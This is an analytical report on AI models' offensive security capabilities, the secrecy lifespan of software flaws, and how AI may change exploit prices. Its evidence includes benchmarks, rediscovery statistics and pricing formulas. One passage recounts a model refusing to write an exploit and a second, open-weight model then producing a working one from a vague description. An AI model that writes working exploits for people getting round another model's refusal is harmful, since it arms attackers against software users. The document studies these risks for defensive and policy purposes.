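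Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, were well behind the best commercial models in spring 2026. The security firm Forescout tested five of them and three commercial models. All eight solved simple exercises in finding flaws, and DeepSeek 3.2 handled its tasks for less than $0.70. Only the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and the commercial Claude Opus 4.6 completed both exploit-building exercises.

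Real software was much harder. Forescout gave each model five tries at finding a serious, exploitable flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, the software behind many Wi-Fi login pages. In 25 runs, the open-weight models found one such flaw, which Forescout already knew about. In 22 of those runs, they reported flaws that didn't exist or that nobody could exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of its five runs, and Forescout's researchers had missed one of the flaws it found. Newer open-weight models would probably do better.

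Forescout then ran an automated system built on Claude against the latest version of OpenNDS. The system raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 itself. A second Claude agent, which could test a running copy of the software, eliminated four more. The last two, about 3% of the original alerts, were new vulnerabilities. An expert who spent an hour on each alert would have needed 72 hours to check them all, but here software did most of the checking.

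An attacker doesn't need a buyer for an exploit of a smart contract. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so an exploit can steal money directly. Cheng and colleagues gave models 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. In a simulation, Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in every one and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

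### The first criminal zero-day linked to AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believes was developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals working together planned to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypasses two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. Google doesn't name the tool, but it reported the flaw to the maker, which has issued a patch.

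Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find and exploit the flaw, largely because of what the exploit's code looks like. The script is full of explanatory notes, has detailed help menus and textbook formatting, and includes a severity score that appears to be made up. Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could have found it by hand and then asked a chatbot for the code. Google also points to the type of flaw: the tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the tool's own security check. Traditional scanners tend to miss logic flaws like this, while language models are increasingly good at spotting them. Google has some experience of what models can find, because it uses its own AI agent, Big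 Sleep, to look for vulnerabilities. But people find logic flaws too, so the type of flaw doesn't prove that a model found this one.

The exploit was also fairly limited, because it works only for someone who already has a valid username and password. Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with it.

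Greenberg's *Google Identifies AI-weaponised Zero-Day Vulnerability* quotes John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, as saying there are "probably many more" zero-days with a link to AI. That seems likely, because a more careful criminal could have deleted the notes and with them much of the evidence. For the same reason, nobody can say how many there are. Google has also seen a hacking group it tracks as UNC2814 ask Gemini for help finding flaws in TP-Link routers, which are among the cheapest targets on Crowdfense's list.

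### Hardened phones and browsers

Full chains against phones and browsers are the most expensive products on brokers' lists, and AI models have started to build them for browsers. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser. In one case, the model wrote the initial exploit on its own, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend that into a full chain, a web page that gives an attacker control of the visitor's operating system.

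In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had built a similar chain during tests led by its security experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. A separate chain gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system. On this evidence OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to get that rating. The rating is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the cost of the chains or the number of failed attempts.

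There is less evidence on phones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, describes a flaw on an up-to-date mobile device that let an app tamper with text-message data. Irregular's browser exploit worked with the sandbox turned off, so a real attack would also have needed a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to find flaws that gave it full control of smartphones, but doesn't say whether an attacker could use them remotely. None of these results is a zero-click chain against a current phone, for which Crowdfense offers up to $7 million.

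Reliability also matters more to a buyer than to a laboratory. A laboratory can let a model fail hundreds of times and keep the one exploit that works, while a spy may get only one chance at a target. Cheng and colleagues describe a promising case for AI. The public exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complex. However, this was only one flaw in one component. The published tests also don't measure whether an exploit would alert its target or survive the next software update, both of which affect what a spy agency will pay.

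Most of these results still depended on experts. Anthropic hired professionals to check its most serious reports before sending them, and Mozilla's staff help choose which code to search. But the expertise needed is shrinking. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. An amateur with such a model could get a working exploit but might not know what it was worth.

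## How long does a secret flaw last, and does AI shorten its life?

An exploit is worth more if the flaw it uses is likely to stay secret for a long time. Before AI models could search code well, the best evidence suggested that good flaws often stayed secret for years. In RAND's 2017 study of one private group's exploits, flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure. If thousands of people now search the same software with similar models, they may often find the same flaws, and the average could fall to months.

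RAND's data end in 2016, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study since. The evidence from 2026 comes from tests of how often models find the same flaws, from public vulnerability records, and from people who handle bug reports or exploits for a living.

### One group's stockpile

Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes 207 exploits from a private research group that RAND calls BUSBY and treats as a stand-in for a government hacking team. The exploits attacked products from 64 makers, most often Microsoft and Linux. BUSBY found nearly all of the flaws itself and built more than 70% of the exploits in a month or less.

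Ablon and her co-author, Andy Bogart, checked which flaws had become public. Averaging the lifespans of only those flaws would have given too low a figure, because the longest-lived flaws were still secret when the study ended. So they used Kaplan-Meier analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each point in time, they calculated what fraction of the flaws that had lasted that long survived to the next point. Multiplying the fractions up to a given year gives the chance that a flaw lasts that long.

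A quarter of BUSBY's flaws became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter were still secret after 9.53 years. The average of 6.9 years comes from a smooth curve fitted to these results.

RAND also calculated how often other people found BUSBY's flaws. At the end of each year, the researchers counted the flaws in the stockpile that someone else had found and disclosed that year. They removed those flaws, added BUSBY's new ones and repeated the count a year later. In the median year, the collision rate, or the share of flaws that others had found and disclosed, was 5.7%. It was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 40% over the whole 14 years.

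### Why 5.7% a year doesn't mean 6.9 years

The collision rate and the average lifespan are different facts, as converting each to a hazard rate shows. The hazard rate is the rate per year at which vulnerabilities that are still secret stop being secret. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the average lifespan is 1/*h* years, and the chance that a flaw becomes public in any one year is 1 − e^(−*h*). An average lifespan of 6.9 years gives a hazard rate of about 0.145 and a yearly chance of 13.5%, while a yearly chance of 5.7% gives a hazard rate of about 0.059 and an average lifespan of 17 years.

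Part of the gap probably exists because the numbers measure different things. A flaw can become public without a collision, and RAND has a separate category for flaws that BUSBY itself killed. The collision rate is also a median, so one disastrous year barely affects it, though such a year does lower the average lifespan. Even the two collision rates don't quite match, since four 90-day periods at 0.87% add up to only about 3.4%.

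The lifespan is therefore the useful measure for a buyer who wants to know how long an exploit will last, because the buyer loses the exploit whatever the cause. The collision rate is closer to what a government needs to decide whether to keep a flaw or tell the maker, because the danger in keeping it is that someone else will find it.

The hazard rate wasn't quite constant either. RAND's quartiles imply a rate of about 0.19 a year for the first year and a half and about 0.14 a year for the next eight. A mixture of easy-to-find and hard-to-find flaws would produce this pattern, because other people find the easy ones early and the hard ones remain. The difference is modest, and in a sample this small it could be due to chance.

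### What bug reports show

For *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records and some internal Google data instead of a secret stockpile. They took 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from four open-source products and counted how many at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
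| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most second reports came quickly. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. These shares are roughly 11 and 23 times RAND's 90-day rate.

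The two studies compared different people. RAND measured how often the public found flaws already held by one skilled group, which had chosen them for use in attacks. Herr and colleagues counted any two finders, whatever their skill, including Google's own automated testing system. Many of the flaws with several finders were probably easy to find. This fits figures that Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues from its bounty platform, where 16.9% of the most severe flaws had a second finder, against 28.1% of those in the next tier. So both studies could be right about the flaws they examined. A serious flaw in a popular product often had a second finder within months, while one that professionals had chosen to keep seldom did.

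Both datasets have serious weaknesses. Herr and colleagues point out that RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 of its flaws, roughly nine a year, and that outsiders can't check them because the data are secret. Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. RAND also found no characteristic that reliably predicted whether a flaw would have a long or short life, probably because its sample was too small.

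A harder problem is that RAND could see only what became public. If a Russian agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it, RAND would have counted the flaw as secret, making its collision rate too low. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that the rate could also be too high, since American agencies and their rivals may look for flaws in very different places. A collision rate also leaves out theft, which is how Peter Williams's exploits got from an American contractor to a Russian broker.

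Herr and colleagues corrected the study they published in July 2017 because it relied on labels in Chrome's bug database, and some "duplicates" were repeated reports from one person or from Google's testing system. Removing these and similar errors lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. Other errors make the rates too low. Two teams found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL credits only one of them in its records. Rediscoveries also go uncounted after a patch, because nobody gains much from reporting a flaw that already has a fix. The time between first and second reports may therefore partly reflect how quickly flaws were patched.

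The finders were also not all independent. When a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one component, others start looking there too. That would be a problem for a purely statistical estimate, but people who hold secret flaws also have to contend with others searching the same component.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

If a program has very many flaws, fixing one may make little difference, because an attacker can use another. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding and patching flaws had little long-term benefit. In *SoK*, a review of AI's effects on vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note that Rescorla had found no clear sign of mature software running out of flaws.

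Andy Ozment replied the same year with evidence of rediscovery. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8% of the flaws had more than one credited finder, though he acknowledged that some of those finders may have been working together. If well-meaning researchers found the same flaws that often, attackers might find them too, and a patch could remove a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have used. In 2006 he and Stuart Schechter reported that researchers were finding flaws in OpenBSD more slowly after years of audits, which suggested that careful work could use up the supply.

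The security expert Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. His proposal to buy them up and have them fixed makes sense only if they are sparse. RAND's results don't settle the question because, as Ablon points out, long lifespans and few collisions could mean that flaws are dense, or just that they are hard to find.

OpenBSD is a good example of how easily people can mistake a slowdown in finding flaws for a shortage of flaws. Twenty years after Ozment and Schechter's study, Mythos Preview found several dozen more there, including one that was already in the code during the study. The slowdown they measured showed that the searchers of the time were finding less, but it couldn't show how much a better searcher would find.

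### Two searchers and a thousand flaws

For someone keeping a flaw secret, the total number of flaws matters less than whether other people are likely to find the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two people each find 50. If every flaw is equally easy to find, each flaw one person finds has a 5% chance of being among the other's 50, so they share 2.5 on average. Now suppose both can find only the same 100 easy flaws, and each still finds 50. Each flaw one person finds now has a 50% chance of being among the other's, so they share 25 on average. The chance that someone else has found a secret flaw is ten times as high, even though the program has the same number of flaws.

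The gap widens as more people search. Suppose ten others each find 50 flaws. If they search at random among all 1,000, a given flaw has a 60% chance of being missed by all ten. If they search only the easy 100, an easy flaw has about a one in a thousand chance of being missed. The other 900 flaws stay secret however many people search this way.

The expected overlap is the product of the two searchers' totals divided by the number of flaws they both draw from. Statisticians often rearrange this formula to estimate the size of a hidden population. If two people each found 50 flaws and 25 were the same, the estimate would be 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. That would leave out the 900 flaws that neither person could find, and someone relying on it might think that a few more months of work would make the program safe. A large number of duplicate reports therefore doesn't prove that flaws are sparse.

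These numbers are made up, but they show what to look for in AI models. A widely available model increases the number of searchers and may also steer them all to the same flaws.

### Do AI models find the same flaws?

The most detailed data on overlap come from ordinary bugs, only some of which affect security. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the bugs that ten models found in 20 open-source projects with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best configuration found only 20.8% of those bugs, but the models mostly found the same ones. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but only a 5% chance of finding one that Luna missed every time. If the models had found bugs at random within each type, both chances would have been 12 to 17%.

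A second run of the same model repeats many findings, but far from all of them. On average, 57% of what one Luna run reported also appeared in another. Paina and colleagues say the pattern fits a stable core of bugs that are found repeatedly, plus an endless pool of rare ones. Similar models therefore resemble both versions of the two-searcher example, because they tend to find the same easy flaws but differ in which of the others they find.

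*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a small test by Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner, found a similar split. When models reported flaws that Snyk's scanner also reports, 85% of those findings appeared in all five identical runs, compared with 14% of the models' other reports. About half of the other reports appeared only once, and some of those may have been false alarms. Still, the models were more consistent on flaws that an ordinary scanner can detect, which are hard to keep secret anyway.

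The type of software matters too. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheap models the files containing real vulnerabilities that AI systems had already found. With some background information, every model found the same 21 vulnerabilities, and none found another 11. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, which are common languages for websites. Nine of the 11 were in C, the main language of operating-system kernels. On this evidence, an exploit for a WordPress add-on, which runs on PHP, would probably stay secret for less time than one for a phone's kernel.

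Models' results differed even more on Windows kernel software. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 parts of Windows without access to the source code. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a zero-day, another model had already examined the same function at the same stage of its own search but never reported a flaw there. The models also differed in how long they kept finding new bugs. GPT-6 Sol found 43 in the last third of its budget, nearly twice as many as in the middle third, while two other models had almost stopped finding any.

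A model that can find flaws other models miss lets its users keep those flaws to themselves for a while. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, giving each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found three of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. But Lbath and colleagues find that open-weight models match the scores of closed ones on security benchmarks after about eight months. If that continues, in less than a year anyone with enough computing power may be able to find a flaw that only the best model can find today.

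### Duplicates in the inbox

Collisions have become common in Linux kernel security reports, according to Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer. He said the kernel's private security list used to get two or three reports a week. By early 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes him as saying that two different people now report the same bug every day, which "never happened before".

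The kernel developers responded by changing their bug-reporting guide, *Security bugs*, which now says that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blames the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes him as saying that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

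This is good evidence that the kernel's maintainers see many duplicate reports, since they deal with them all day. But they haven't published a count, and some of the duplicates concern bugs that had been fixed in the kernel weeks earlier, so they aren't cases of two parties holding the same secret.

Duplicates can become more common because there are more reports. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. The list gets roughly 20 times as many reports as two years earlier, so about 400 times as many pairs could match. Duplicates could have gone from very rare to daily even if any two reports were no more likely to match than before, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI searches are more alike than human ones. Even then, a secret flaw would face about 20 times as many chances of discovery.

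Anthropic's records show a far lower rate of duplicates than the 12.7% in Herr and colleagues' data. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected partners. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts* reports that five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger marked only two findings as duplicates. About 2,500 findings had reached a maintainer by then, so the recorded rate was below 0.1%. That may be partly because few outsiders had a model this good. The ledger may also not label every duplicate, since Anthropic includes duplicates among the findings it counts as real. The gap between the two rates is so large that incomplete labelling seems likely.

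Lbath and colleagues give dates for one collision. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks of each other, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. This shows that AI-era collisions can include attackers, but one case can't show how often they do.

### Old flaws are coming to light

Lbath and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The catalogue gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among flaws whose code they could date, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. They found no sign that the supply was running out.

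Most of that increase followed the overall rise in reports. Outside the Linux kernel, the age of the code is known for only 2 to 3% of entries. Few entries name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is due to AI. Less than 3% of all entries credit an AI system, but the true share is certainly higher.

A flaw's age also differs from its lifespan as a secret, which begins only when someone finds it. But if an agency found it years ago, public disclosure ends the secret.

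For a rough estimate, suppose that BUSBY's flaws were typical of all old, severe flaws and that the number of undiscovered flaws has barely changed. A 6-fold to 11-fold rise in disclosures would then raise the hazard rate from collisions by the same factor, from 0.059 to between 0.35 and 0.65 a year. The chance of losing a secret flaw to another finder within a year would rise from 5.7% to between 30% and 48%, and the average time before a collision would fall from 17 years to between about 1.5 and 3 years.

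This calculation is probably too pessimistic for the holders of the best exploits. Professionals pick flaws partly because other people are unlikely to find them, and the new reports may come mostly from the stable core of flaws that every model finds. Many of the severe flaws in the catalogue would also be useless to a spy. The calculation may be more accurate for an ordinary exploit whose owner found the flaw with a popular model.

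In the Windows experiment, the seven models found more than 200 vulnerabilities in one version of Windows, and 146 of them still caused a crash in a version released nine months later. At least a quarter had therefore stopped working, compared with the loss of about 10% that RAND's average lifespan would predict. However, some crashes may have stopped for reasons other than a fix, and these were flaws that models can find rather than ones that an experienced team had decided to keep.

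### The half-day

Some people in the exploit business already assume that secret flaws won't stay secret for long. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who runs the security firm Margin Research, uses the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search heavily. It works as well as any other zero-day, but the buyer has to assume that rivals or the software's maker will find the flaw soon. d'Antoine describes it as already "halfway to n", meaning halfway to being an n-day.

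Many of the best exploit developers now work for AI companies, she says, and their knowledge goes into models that thousands of others can use. The companies have good reason to train and test their models on the most popular software, which exploit buyers also want to attack. She concludes that half-days are most likely in the products where exploits used to be most valuable. She expects owners of a half-day to use it quickly and buyers to worry about an expiry date they can't know, which would affect what they are willing to pay.

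She also raises a risk that collision rates don't measure. A researcher who finds a flaw with someone else's tool may have shared the secret with the tool's owner. With a commercial model, the code and the finding normally pass through the model maker's computers. A government customer might refuse an exploit for that reason alone, even if nobody else ever found the flaw. Running an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine avoids the problem.

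The idea of a half-day is useful, but d'Antoine doesn't measure how long one lasts. Her main evidence is the surge in public vulnerability reports, which she admits doesn't closely track the number of useful exploits. Her claim that hand-crafted exploits are "dead or numbered" also looks too strong. The tests on C code and Windows suggest that many flaws remain difficult for most models to find, and an exploit chain that depends on such a flaw may keep its value much longer. But a chain with even one easily found flaw is a half-day unless its owner has a replacement ready.

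### When a rumour is enough

A model finds a flaw much more easily if someone tells it roughly where to look. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw this happen in August 2026 after he posted a fix for a flaw in some OCaml web software so that other developers could discuss it before its release. Within about ten minutes, according to his account quoted in Willison (2026), his website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. He says it is normally reasonable to release a fix within a week or two.

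Madhavapeddy then tried it himself. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Claude Fable refused to help, but the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working exploit in under a minute from a vague description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" now seems to be enough for attackers.

The attackers behind the probes, if that's what they were, could read the fix itself, so they didn't need a rumour. Automated probes are also common on the web, so the ten-minute gap could have been partly a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own test is closer to a rediscovery from a rumour, but he already knew the answer and could tell when the model had found it, and he tested only one flaw in one piece of web software. Even so, the result is plausible, because a hint cuts a search of a whole program down to a few files,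 and Xint's test had already shown how few resources a narrow search can need.

This is a serious problem for embargoes, in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep quiet until a fix is ready. Software makers commonly get 90 days. Lbath and colleagues point out that this arrangement assumes discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. RAND's 0.87% figure supported that assumption for flaws held by a secretive professional team, but Herr and colleagues' 2017 figures for Chrome and Android were already much less reassuring.

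Hints about a flaw can also spread during an embargo, because developers have to discuss it, test a patch and warn the companies that distribute the software. If a vague description is enough to recreate the exploit, telling more people makes the flaw more dangerous even if nobody leaks the details. Willison takes Madhavapeddy's experience to mean that open-source projects need a new process.

The Linux kernel already allowed shorter embargoes than most projects. Its *Security bugs* documentation page lets developers delay a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Fixes for bugs that are already public go out immediately. The kernel team now treats every bug found with AI as public, which in effect ends embargoes for those bugs, although it still asks finders not to publish the code that triggers them. This makes sense if someone else will find the bug the same day. But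 models also find rare, scattered flaws, and treating one of those as public could tell attackers about something they would otherwise have missed for years.

### How to measure it

The best way to find out whether AI has shortened lifespans would be to repeat RAND's study with several private groups. Ablon said in 2017 that comparing several private collections would be ideal. Each group would tell a trusted reviewer when and how it found each flaw, what kind of software the flaw was in, and when and why it stopped being secret. Researchers could then calculate the hazard rate for each year and see whether it rose as models improved, separately for phones, browsers, kernels and websites. They would need to know why each flaw was lost, because a maker can remove one by chance while rewriting its code, which isn't evidence of a collision. The reviewer could also count the flaws that appear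 in more than one collection, which can't be done from public records.

Brokers and intelligence agencies would probably refuse. A list of working exploits from several owners would be an extraordinary target for thieves.

Anthropic could run a more modest study with the flaws it already has. When VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger, about 90% of the findings hadn't yet reached a maintainer. Anthropic could track how often someone else reports or fixes the confirmed ones first, without delaying any of its own reports. At RAND's collision rate, 1,000 such flaws would produce about 57 collisions in a year, and at six times RAND's hazard rate they would produce about 300. That difference would be obvious within months. To learn whether the result also applies to flaws that models tend to miss, Anthropic would need a comparison group of flaws that people found without AI.

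## Will exploit prices fall?

AI could lower the price of an exploit in two ways. It could help other people find the same flaw sooner, leaving a buyer less time to use the exploit before the flaw is patched. It could also help buyers find similar flaws cheaply themselves, so they would have less reason to pay someone else for one. Simple formulas show how large each effect could be, but the results are hard to check because nobody seems to have published the price of a sale made since the strongest models of 2026 came out.

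### The effect of a shorter life

Suppose that access to a target is worth *v* dollars a year to a buyer, who discounts the future at a rate of *r* a year because access now is worth more than access later. If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance that the exploit still works after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Access at that moment is therefore worth *v* × e^(−*ht*) × e^(−*rt*) today. Adding this up over all future moments gives the most the buyer should pay:

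Lifespan limit = *v* / (*r* + *h*)

If *v* is $1 million and *r* is 10%, RAND's average lifespan of 6.9 years gives a limit of about $4.1 million. An average lifespan of one year gives $0.9 million, and three months gives $0.24 million. Both inputs are made up, but changing *v* would not change the ratios between the three limits.

The formula assumes that the hazard rate stays constant, that access is worth the same every year and that the exploit costs nothing to maintain. Upkeep can be included by subtracting its annual cost from *v*. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year. If access were worth $5 million a year and the chain lasted a year on average, that upkeep would cut the limit from $4.5 million to $2.4 million.

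The assumption that an exploit's value stays steady is a bigger one. A criminal who plans a single attack a month from now only needs the exploit to survive that month. Cutting the average lifespan from 6.9 years to three months lowers the chance of that from about 99% to 72%, so the most the criminal should pay falls by about 27%. For a buyer who wants lasting access, the maximum falls by 94%. This fits d'Antoine's view that a half-day is briefly as valuable as any other zero-day. It also suggests that shorter lifespans would shift sales towards buyers who plan to use an exploit immediately.

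### Making instead of buying

A buyer who could make an equivalent exploit shouldn't pay more for one than making it would cost, including failed attempts and the time spent without access:

Make-or-buy limit = *c* / *p* + *v* × *d*

Here *c* is the cost of one attempt, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, and *d* is the total delay in years.

In August 2026, the security firm XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws into a Chrome exploit chain that runs code on a Windows computer when the user loads a web page (The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain*, 2026). The work used a model that anyone can buy access to, and took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges. Dolan-Gavitt, who describes building the chain in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026), estimates that a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models.

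Six days without access costs the buyer in the example about $16,000, so with a team as good as XBOW's, its make-or-buy limit would be about $56,000. Under the older method, pay for the four researchers would have been between $500,000 and $750,000 if each cost $250,000 a year, and the delay would have cost the buyer as much again.

But most buyers don't have XBOW's experience. The company set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. A newcomer who needed seven months would lose about $580,000 worth of access, so the limit would be about $620,000 even if the AI charges stayed at $40,000. The table gives the lower of the two limits for each kind of buyer.

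| Average lifespan | Buyer who can't make an exploit | Newcomer | Experienced team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | $4.1 million | $620,000 | $56,000 |
| 1 year | $910,000 | $620,000 | $56,000 |
| 3 months | $240,000 | $240,000 | $56,000 |

The make-or-buy limit sets the most the newcomer would pay until the average lifespan of an exploit drops below about eight months. Below that, an exploit stops working too soon to be worth $620,000 to the newcomer, whether bought or made. Only the lifespan limit applies to a buyer who can't make exploits, which is one reason a small agency might pay more than the National Security Agency for the same exploit.

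The experienced team's $56,000 limit is too low for a real spy agency. It leaves out the researcher's pay and the months of earlier work. XBOW also only had to prove that its chain worked by opening the Calculator program, while a spy agency needs an exploit that stays hidden and survives updates. Attempts can also fail. One version of XBOW's chain relied on a flaw that Google already knew about, and XBOW had to replace that part with a spare. If only one six-day attempt in four succeeded, the limit would be about $226,000. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes another AI-assisted Chrome chain, with five flaws, that took three months of part-time work. That delay alone would cost the example buyer $250,000.

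For software with weaker defences, the limit can be very low. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that a model found a flaw in WordPress and used it to gain full control of the server for about $25. Crowdfense's advertised maximum for a WordPress exploit is 20,000 times as much. Even if only one search in a hundred worked, a buyer could run a hundred at once for about $2,500 in less than a day. But those searches might all find the same flaw, and other people's searches might find it too.

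D'Antoine worries about customers who believe they have a shortcut that will produce all the exploits they could ever need. Even if they are wrong, these customers could bargain harder and push prices down before their own searches have found anything.

### Collapse, split or sudden gluts

The case for a general collapse in prices starts from the cost of expert labour. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws professionally, argues that a shortage of expert attention, as well as technical defences, has protected software. The best researchers studied browsers and phones because those paid best, and mostly ignored routers, printers and hospital systems, but AI agents can study everything. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* argues that exploit development as people know it is dead for anyone who can afford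 enough computing power.

Neither piece forecasts exploit prices. Prices would fall generally if buyers were mostly paying for expert time, but they also pay for secrecy and upkeep. Ptacek reports objections from researchers he consulted. One expects layered defences to keep exploits hard to develop even when flaws are easy to find. Another points out that experts have never written down many of their techniques, so models may not be able to reproduce them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for human researchers at the very top of the market, where prices are highest.

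Pesoli and colleagues reject "a single price collapse". They expect unchecked reports to become cheap, reports with proof and a tested fix to become more valuable, and working exploit chains to remain a separate product. They think prices depend on usefulness, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the buyer's alternatives, as well as production costs. They don't model supply and demand, so their forecast is an informed judgement.

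Ellis, building on Dowd's talks, expects the market to split by type of customer. A few governments will pay millions for exploit chains with ongoing maintenance, many smaller agencies will buy simple push-button tools, and the companies in between will struggle. He thinks prices at the top keep rising because the difficulty of assembling and maintaining a chain is growing faster than AI is reducing the cost of finding flaws. For the cheaper end, he cites Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police and increased its revenue by 23% in 2024. That shows strong demand for simple tools, but it doesn't show that mid-sized companies are struggling. Ellis himself mentions that Paragon, a mid-sized spyware company, has found customers among local police forces.

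In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE argues that flaws every model finds are worth roughly nothing because nobody can keep them exclusive, while flaws only one system finds become more valuable each time the common tools improve. This is plausible, given how often models repeat one another's easy findings. His price evidence is weaker. He points out that the top broker offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million, but the latest of those offers date from 2024, so they can't show how the market responded to models that came out two years later. His company, which sells AI vulnerability discovery, also has an obvious interest in the idea that rare discoveries are valuable.

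XBOW's result casts doubt on the expectation that exploit chains against hardened targets will hold their price. Chrome is one of the best-defended programs in the world, and brokers advertise millions for a chain against it. If many teams can soon do what XBOW did in six days, Chrome chains could become cheap too. Vlcek allows for this, since he expects each new model to turn some rare flaws into common ones. The forecast that prices will split is therefore safer than any forecast of which products will end up on which side.

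d'Antoine expects volatility. She thinks the market for half-days could become oversupplied and then undersupplied very quickly, depending on the product, the time of year and which open models are leading. Sellers typically hunt for an exploit first and look for a buyer afterwards, and the exploit may lose its value while they wait. A customer may also end up with several exploits that do the same job.

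Under the lifespan limit, such swings could be sharp. If a new model raises the hazard rate for one product from 0.5 to 4 a year, the most an exploit could sell for, with the same $1 million buyer, drops from $1.7 million to $0.24 million on the day of the release, before anyone has patched a flaw. If the maker then uses the model to fix everything it can find, only flaws the model misses will remain. Their hazard rate will be lower and few people will have exploits for them to sell, so the price could jump back up.

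There may already be enough flaws to create a glut of exploits. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws found by AI lead to remote code execution. But this year's surge in public disclosures first reduces the stock of secret flaws, and the surge doesn't show how many flaws are for sale.

### Prices so far

Public prices are too few and too old to show which forecast is right. Zerodium has apparently closed, and Crowdfense was still using its 2024 price list in early 2026.

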